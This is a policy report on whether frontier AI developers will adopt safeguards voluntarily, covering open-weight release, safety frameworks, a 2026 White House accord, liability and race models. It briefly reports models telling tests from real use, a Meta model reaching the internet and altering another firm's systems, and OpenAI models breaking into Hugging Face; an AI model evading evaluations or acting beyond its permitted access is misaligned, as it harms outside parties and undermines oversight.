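# Whether AI developers will adopt adequate safeguards voluntarily, and the case for requiring them by law

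## Models, weights, safeguards and what counts as adequate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China. They decide largely for themselves how much to test a model before release, what protections to put around it, and whether outsiders may have a copy. In this report, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model causes serious harm, such as testing, filters, monitoring, or training the model to refuse certain requests.

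The harms include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. People who never bought or used the model would bear much of the damage. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is the usual reason to doubt that a company will spend enough on prevention unless the law requires it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law.

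### From training to release

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that training sets these numbers by running the model through a vast number of examples. Engineers and lawmakers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but someone who already has the weights needs far less money to run or alter it.

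Before training a model, a developer can remove hazardous material, such as virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns certain things. This filtering is expensive and error-prone, and Bengio and colleagues report that it seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour. The developer then trains the model on the remaining data, which takes most of the computing power, and afterwards refines it with human ratings of its answers. This later phase includes refusal training, in which engineers write prompts that trick the model into complying with harmful requests ("jailbreaks") and train it to refuse them. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, and one crowdsourcing project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

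Next the developer tests what the model can do, and its own staff often start using it before anyone outside can. Evaluators check, for example, whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Red teams look for inputs that make it misbehave. The safeguards that matter most at this stage are security against theft of the weights, monitoring of internal use, and sandboxes, closed computing environments that keep a model from acting on outside systems. Some risk exists even if the company never sells the model, so OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest danger level, whatever the plans for deployment. The evaluation group METR quotes that rule in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies.

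In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so evaluations can miss dangerous abilities.

Once customers have access to a model, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, close them, and fix flaws as they are found. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. Even so, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to a November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

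### Hosted and open-weight release

Filters, account bans and repairs all depend on the developer running the model. The developer of a hosted model runs it, alone or through a partner, and the weights stay on their servers while users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machine or a rented one. People often call such models "open source", which tends to overstate what the developer has released, since the training data and code usually stay private, but control over the model depends on who has the weights.

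| What a developer may want to do after release | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Logs and monitors on its own servers | No view of the copies that others run |
| Stop a harmful request or user | Filters and account bans | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Fix a flaw | One change reaches every user | Users choose whether to adopt the new version |
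| Withdraw the model | Switch off access | Download sites can remove it, but existing copies remain |
| Rely on refusal training | It holds until a user finds a way around it | Anyone with the weights can try to train it away |

The French company Mistral gave up as much control as possible over its Mixtral 8x7B model when it published the model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as NTIA notes, is designed so that no one party can control it. A company that hosts a model can publish the model's weights at any time, but it can never take them back.

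*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes weights itself. It argues that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from it, and should therefore set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model of the same ability. Developers also have to protect against misuse earlier, because identity checks on users and filters on the interface no longer apply once the weights are published. For its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI let vetted security partners test first, then offered hosted access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The framework binds nobody, but it has some value because a company with a commercial stake in open weights has accepted a stricter threshold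 for them.

The two kinds of release are less distinct in practice. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data), which can also override its safeguards. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights has everything that someone who downloads published weights has. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can examine the model directly and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company.

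### Three meanings of "adequate"

Two people can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether its safeguards were adequate, because "adequate" has at least three meanings.

By one test, a company's safeguards are adequate if it followed its own safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Outsiders can apply this test fairly easily when the company discloses enough, but the company sets the standard. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers each agreed to define the risks they would deem "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

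Adequacy can also be judged against good industry practice, meaning what careful developers of comparable models do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a rough picture of that practice: all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. At least on paper, then, developers agree on some points and differ on others. In mid-2025 there was hardly any established practice for publishing weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly, and observed that one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

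"Adequate" can also mean that the safeguards keep the risk to outsiders acceptably low. This meaning matters to the people who would bear the harm, and it is the hardest to measure. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones: broadly acceptable, tolerable only with extra measures, and unacceptable. A release's zone depends on what the model can do, who could get hold of it, where it would run, and how well the surrounding society could absorb the damage. By that reasoning, a model might be acceptable only where DNA suppliers must screen their orders.

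Analysts often consider only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA adopted this measure so that open-weight models would not face stricter rules than other systems posing a similar risk. But Bengio and colleagues point out that many releases can each add little enough risk to pass while the total risk grows substantially.

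Meta's conduct in 2025 shows how a company could keep its promises and still fail the public. That year Meta published the weights of its most advanced models to date without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. Özcan and colleagues note that the framework contained no commitment to disclose one, so Meta broke no promise on that point. METR recorded in December 2025 that Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model's tendency to act against what people intend). Suppose, for illustration, that Meta's models had been exceptionally good at manipulating people on a large scale. Meta could have run every test its framework required, crossed no threshold, published the weights and kept its word. The public would then have been exposed to a risk that Meta had never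 promised to test for, and Meta could not have withdrawn the models.

### Promises, frameworks, rules and liability

Four kinds of constraint can hold a developer to some standard. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep, so the penalty for breaking it is a damaged reputation and perhaps the loss of customers or staff. A safety framework usually starts as a more detailed voluntary commitment that sets out what the company will do if a model has certain capabilities. The company can rewrite its framework, and all twelve of the frameworks that METR compared include provisions for revising them.

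A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty for breach, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Under liability, an injured person sues after the harm, and the developer pays if a court holds it responsible. The prospect of paying can make a company careful, but less so where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or where nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Tracing is especially difficult with published weights, because the developer has no record of who used them.

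These constraints overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which gives legal force to documents the companies draft themselves. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice helps developers meet binding duties under the AI Act.

Developers made voluntary promises before they faced legal duties. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Where the pledges named particular systems, they covered only models more powerful than the most advanced ones at the time, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. The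 first safety framework appeared that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. President Biden had meanwhile set reporting requirements for developers by executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Statutory duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in the European Union in August 2025, and SB 53 followed in January 2026. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models on 2 August 2026, a date that BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights. On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. Its text leaves open the possibility of later legislation, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

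### Where the positions part

Supporters of voluntary safeguards argue that companies know their models best and have their own reasons to be careful, so promises and outside audits can be enough, without holding back useful products. Advocates of legal duties reply that competition rewards companies that skip safeguards, and that adequate safeguards will become normal only if the law binds every competitor. Others would let industry write the detailed rules, since the technology changes faster than statutes do, and have government enforce them. Opponents of restrictions on publishing weights or training frontier models argue that such limits would sacrifice research, competition and wide access to prevent harms that the evidence does not yet establish.

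This disagreement is partly about values, above all how much risk a company may impose on strangers, but much of it is about facts. If developers have mostly kept their promises, even when that delayed a product, the case for legal requirements is weaker. If they broke them whenever a rival pulled ahead, new promises would offer little assurance, however well drafted. Safeguards that stayed in place after a model's weights were published would remove a main reason for restricting release, but if anyone can remove them in an afternoon, safety depends almost entirely on the decision to publish.

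The first laws are also evidence, but it is unclear whether they changed what companies do or only made companies write down what they were already doing. A national restriction could make domestic developers lose business without making anyone safer if foreign developers keep publishing equally capable models.

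## The case for relying on developers

Those who would leave safeguards to developers argue that the people who build a model understand it better than any official does, and that their company loses customers, staff and money if the model causes harm. On this view, government should punish people who misuse AI and otherwise let companies find out what works. An essay in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, calls self-regulation the most promising path to sensible measures. President Trump appealed to the companies' expertise in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it "very hard" to get into such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial argument the same day: "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"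 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called that line the day's credo.

Several incentives lie behind it, and they protect different people.

### What a careless developer stands to lose

Business customers put the most direct pressure on developers to adopt safeguards. A bank that runs its customer service on a model suffers when the model invents figures or leaks records. Before signing a contract, the bank can ask for test results and guarantees, and it can go to a rival if the answers are poor. The developer therefore has a reason to invest in reliability and data security. Customer demand does much less to prevent harm to outsiders, because the bank is buying protection for itself. Blocking virology questions to keep the model from helping a stranger culture a virus adds nothing to the product's value for the bank.

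Reputation gives companies a reason to avoid more kinds of harm. A company that makes a public promise knows that officials and the public are watching, and that breaking the promise may bring outrage and then legislation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford calls this an implicit threat and thinks companies take it seriously, provided that governments and people pay attention. A company's reputation suffers only for what outsiders find out about, though. The public usually notices when a released model goes wrong, but may never learn that a company skipped a test if nothing happens as a result.

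Investors could also demand caution, since a disaster might destroy what they own. The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Reuters reporting that Basu summarises. The company evidently expected investors to buy the shares despite the warning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". His statement shows some concern for safety, but it also implies that shareholders in a listed company might make such decisions harder. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

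### The Race to the Top

Recruitment is the incentive that a developer has explained in most detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes three ways one company's good practices can spread to its rivals, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy them to compete for staff. And when a company shares its analysis of the risks, the public can oversee the whole industry better. Amodei adds that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

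When Anthropic adopts a practice and a candidate with several offers chooses the company because of it, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media, and he compares the whole process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

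This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them over a missing safeguard will learn how much the omission hurts it. It should work best for practices that candidates can see and that hurt the company less than losing researchers would. Publishing a risk assessment probably qualifies, but holding back a flagship model for six months while a competitor sells one might not. The evidence is also thin, since Amodei is describing his own company's success and does not name the practices or the rivals in his account of hiring.

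In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to its models and processes. Amodei notes that the White House accord of 29 September then called for similar steps across the industry. This sequence is consistent with a Race to the Top, but the companies had also just disclosed a run of security incidents, and the president had called them to the White House, so Anthropic's example was at most one cause among several. The accord's provision is also weaker than Anthropic's commitment, since it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify a level of access.

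Amodei concedes that a company that leads the field does more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds the field up. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents the Race to the Top as a counterweight. He is the best-known advocate of leading by example, but he does not think it is enough, and the same essay proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

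### Promises as a trial run for law

Another argument for voluntary commitments is that they let lawmakers see whether a practice works before requiring it. Wildeford points out that legislators who regulate AI in advance must anticipate harms that nobody has studied well and rely on immature safeguards, so they can easily get it wrong. His cautionary example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which a full environmental review has sometimes taken more than four or five years, delaying clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

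Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for federal regulation. Wildeford expects AI to go through similar stages, from one company's internal policy to joint commitments, then to common industry practice, and finally to law if too few companies comply. California's SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory, partly confirms this prediction.

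Developers can also change their promises faster than legislators can change statutes. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological advances and an "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force, according to Duball. A developer can rewrite its safety framework as soon as a new danger appears. But it can also weaken the framework because a rival has released something better, which removes the protection just when the company is most tempted to do without it.

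Wildeford thinks the gradual route may be too slow. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and it could learn from its accidents. He also cites a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Learning from accidents fails if the first accident is global. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but that governments will soon need stronger measures. His essay therefore supports using commitments to prepare for regulation, but gives little support to using them as a substitute for it.

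### The White House accord of September 2026

The fullest recent test of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Some reports call the accord by its printed title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House pledge, are not on the list.

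The companies made four commitments:

- Each will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
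- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text they signed states that the four layers together will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Yet none of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The reports go to the board, so customers and the public would have to trust the board's account of them. Reputation can do little to enforce a standard when outsiders cannot see the results.

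The accord has no enforcement mechanism and created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can back such a warning only with publicity or with powers that other agencies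 already hold.

The original accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, and the White House then published them. Reports of that meeting list Musk's SpaceX where the September reports list xAI. The table combines the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) with the gaps identified in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

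| Commitment | What the companies should do, and when | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | No date for putting the controls fully into practice, and no definition of the "critical areas" they must cover |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | No date for fixing the problems it finds |
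| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | No date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | No stated consequence if the committee finds a breach |

The roadmaps should also deal with cybersecurity and biosecurity, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) repeats that the consequences of missing a deadline are unclear. The deadlines still improve the accord, because by February 2027 anyone can ask each company whether it has appointed an auditor and convened its board committee, and a company that has done neither will find it hard to explain why. But these questions are about organisation, and a company could meet every deadline with weak controls because it writes the minimum standards itself. The accord can therefore show whether safeguards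 are adequate by the company's own standard, but not whether they keep the risk to outsiders acceptably low.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" and a path toward a standard for self-regulation. He also noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

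Writers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank more sympathetic to regulation, set out the main objection before the accord existed. The 2024 Brookings article *With AI we need both competition and safety* warned that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to deal with the consequences. In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* rejected both exclusive self-regulation and strict government approval of each model before release. It argued that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress could restore that trust. Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, another Brookings article published shortly before the signing, focused on the need for labs to make decisions in the public interest.

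The accord partly addresses this objection because six large competitors accepted the same four duties at the same time, so none has to fear being the only one paying for an auditor. But developers that did not sign are not bound by it, and a signatory that falls behind can stop complying without legal penalty.

Companies are still making new voluntary agreements. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" for a human-centred approach to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the agreement grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

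### Federal review before release

The US government has also asked to see some models before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) describes an executive order under which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Participation is voluntary, and the government can neither approve nor block a launch. The reviews might still help, because the agencies know things about attackers that companies do not, and a developer warned of a serious flaw would have a strong reason to fix it. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. In August 2026 Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote that little was known about the programme, which he called secretive.

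One publicly known detail is that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt such models from a safety review.

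His example is Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during cybersecurity testing through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, publishing the weights would remove the newer model from the review, although it could misbehave in the same way. The exclusion looks especially odd because nobody can withdraw published weights, so a check before release matters more for the open model.

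MacCarthy also calls the programme "voluntary in name only", because any company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, cooperation by developers would be poor evidence that promises work by themselves. It would show that companies keep promises when they fear something worse. That fear fades if they come to believe that no rule will follow, and in September 2026 Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

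### Lawsuits and insurance

Supporters of the voluntary approach also answer the problem of harm to outsiders by arguing that fear of lawsuits will keep companies careful, without a regulator deciding in advance which precautions are right. Voluntary commitments can strengthen this pressure. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a safeguard that begins as a voluntary commitment can become the legal standard for all of them. Wildeford takes this argument from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, which applies it to careless development, AI systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and missing safeguards against malicious users. However, a careless developer whose rivals are equally lax can also cite their practice in its defence.

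Existing laws already cover some misuse. When a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, US regulators used a 1991 telephone law to fine him $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. Those penalties fell on the user and the carrier, so they do little to make model developers more careful.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation where companies know more about the risk than officials do, and where running a regulator would cost more than the occasional trial. Both points favour relying on developers. But he also argued that lawsuits deter too little when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, a problem he examined further in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). They also deter too little when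 the company may escape a suit, either because nobody can trace the harm to its cause or because each victim loses too little to make suing worthwhile.

A simple formula illustrates how these conditions combine. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. Society gains from the safeguard if *c* is less than *d* × *H*. A developer with assets *A*, whose victims would sue and win with probability *q*, saves only *d* × *q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*). For example, a $400 million safeguard that removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster saves society $2.5 billion on average. A developer with $500 billion in assets saves at most $250 million, or $125 million if victims would sue and win only half the time, so it would lose money by adopting the safeguard.

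The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball, drawing on *Wired*'s coverage, reports that they allege a breach of California's computer fraud law and cite the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the models acted on their own.

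Shavell's conditions hardly apply to this case. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, a small fraction of which would far exceed the likely cost of one break-in. The models were OpenAI's own, so the plaintiffs know whom to sue. And a class action lets people with small losses share the expense of a trial. If liability works anywhere in AI, it should work here. Yet the possibility of such a suit did not prevent the incident. The plaintiffs also rely on two statutes, so the case is weak evidence that courts can do without legislation.

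Every condition changes if the harm is a pandemic rather than a break-in. The damage could exceed the value of any developer, and much of that value would disappear after the disaster anyway. Investigators might never learn which model had helped the attacker. Victims would be spread across the world, and many would be dead. Lawsuits are therefore a reasonable substitute for regulation when the damage is moderate and traceable, but a poor one for the catastrophes people fear most from frontier models. Uncertainty about the law makes lawsuits a weaker substitute still. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

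Insurance could in principle fill some of the gap. An insurer that must pay the claims has a reason to inspect developers, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover reckless ones, which would make it a kind of private regulator. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. Their funds are limited too. Shavell's 1986 article also explains why a developer might not buy enough cover. If a company could never pay for the full harm, part of its premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Legislators can correct this by requiring developers to buy insurance, as they do for drivers, but that requirement would itself be a binding rule.

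## The case that competition leads developers to skip safeguards

The main argument for legal duties is that even careful people who run competing AI companies will use fewer safeguards than they themselves would like. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask why companies that want the same thing cannot arrange it.

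### Four premises

Safeguards take time and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists the costs of testing, curating data and studying a system's effects on society. It also includes the revenue lost when a safeguard makes a product worse, such as a speed limit on a self-driving car, or when a company never builds a product, such as a facial recognition tool that might undermine civil liberties. Some researchers speak of an "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a burden on both computing power and time. Business customers will pay for some safeguards, such as reliability tests, so the argument that competition leads developers to skip safeguards applies to the ones customers won't pay for.

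Delaying a release benefits rivals. The first company to offer a new ability can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it can secure scarce researchers, chips and data. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. The premise that delay benefits rivals is the most open to doubt, and if it is false, a company loses little by testing for another month. Askell and colleagues concede that it may be false for AI, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other markets find that latecomers often do better.

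Much of the harm from AI systems falls on people other than the developer and its customers. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, the harm to her doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to invest least in safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues note that some of the people harmed may not have been born yet, so they can't boycott a company or sue it.

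Finally, no company can bind the others to adopt safeguards. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Without an agreement, a company may make its caution depend on its position in the race. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic did so in early 2026, when it narrowed its pledge to delay dangerous models so that it applies only when the company believes it has a significant lead.

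### A game with two developers

For example, suppose two developers share a market worth 100, and safeguards cost each of them 10. If both use safeguards, each earns 50 and nets 40. If only one does, the other reaches customers sooner and earns 70. It expects to lose 10 through accidents, so it nets 60, while the developer with safeguards earns 30 and nets 20. If both skip safeguards, each again earns 50 but expects to lose 20, because an accident at either company drives customers away from both, so each nets 30.

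| | Rival uses safeguards | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses safeguards | Nets 40 (rival 40) | Nets 20 (rival 60) |
| Developer skips them | Nets 60 (rival 20) | Nets 30 (rival 30) |

A developer does better by skipping safeguards whatever its rival does. It nets 60 instead of 40 if the rival is careful, and 30 instead of 20 if the rival is careless. Both therefore skip safeguards and net 30 each, although each would have netted 40 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

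With an expected penalty above 20, using safeguards becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If regulators detect only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 40. With an expected penalty of 15, skipping safeguards still yields a higher payoff against a rival that uses them (45 versus 40) but a lower one against a rival that skips them (15 versus 20), so one developer would use safeguards and the other would not.

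Losing customers worth more than 20 would also deter a developer from skipping safeguards, without a law, but customers can punish a careless developer only if they have a careful one to switch to. Suppose a developer that skips safeguards loses 25 from departing customers when its rival is careful and nothing when both are careless. Against a careful rival, skipping then earns it 35, less than the 40 it would earn by using safeguards. Against a careless rival, skipping earns it 30, more than the 20 it would earn by using them. Each developer therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to use safeguards and also for both to skip them. A fine avoids this problem because it applies whatever the rival does.

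The two developers will also compete again. If each can see what the other did, it can promise to use safeguards for as long as the other does. A developer that then skips them gains 20 once but loses 10 in every later round, which leaves it worse off if it values the next round at more than about 67% of the present one. If a lapse stays hidden for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 82%. Rivals can therefore restrain themselves, but only if they put enough value on later rounds and can detect lapses quickly.

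Harm to outsiders does not appear in any of these payoffs. Suppose each careless developer does them expected harm of 50.

| Outcome | Developers' combined net | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use safeguards | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| One skips | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Both skip | 60 | 100 | −40 |

Neither developer pays the 50, so neither changes its choice. But if neither cooperates, the two companies lose 20 between them, and the total loss to everyone is 120. If only one lapses, money still moves from one company to the other, but other people now lose 50 as well.

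The externality would remain even if the race disappeared. Suppose safeguards cost 25 instead of 10. Two careful developers would net 25 each, less than the 30 each nets when both are careless, so they would leave safeguards out of even a perfectly enforced agreement. Yet safeguards would still raise the total, including the effects on outsiders, by 90 (from −40 to 50). Rivals can in principle end a race by agreeing among themselves, but they have no commercial reason to agree on precautions that benefit only other people.

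### The number of rivals, their enmity and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

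Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

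They also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *μ* set to 2, so differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
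| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The danger here generally rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. However, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information is harmful because it lets a team see when cutting corners would help it. A leader has a reason to drop precautions if it can see a rival close behind, but it will not know that it needs to if it knows nothing about its rivals.

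These results depend on there being a single prize, which one team wins once. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, and the teams choose at the same time, so they cannot respond to each other. Full enmity is also an extreme assumption, since it means that a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe.

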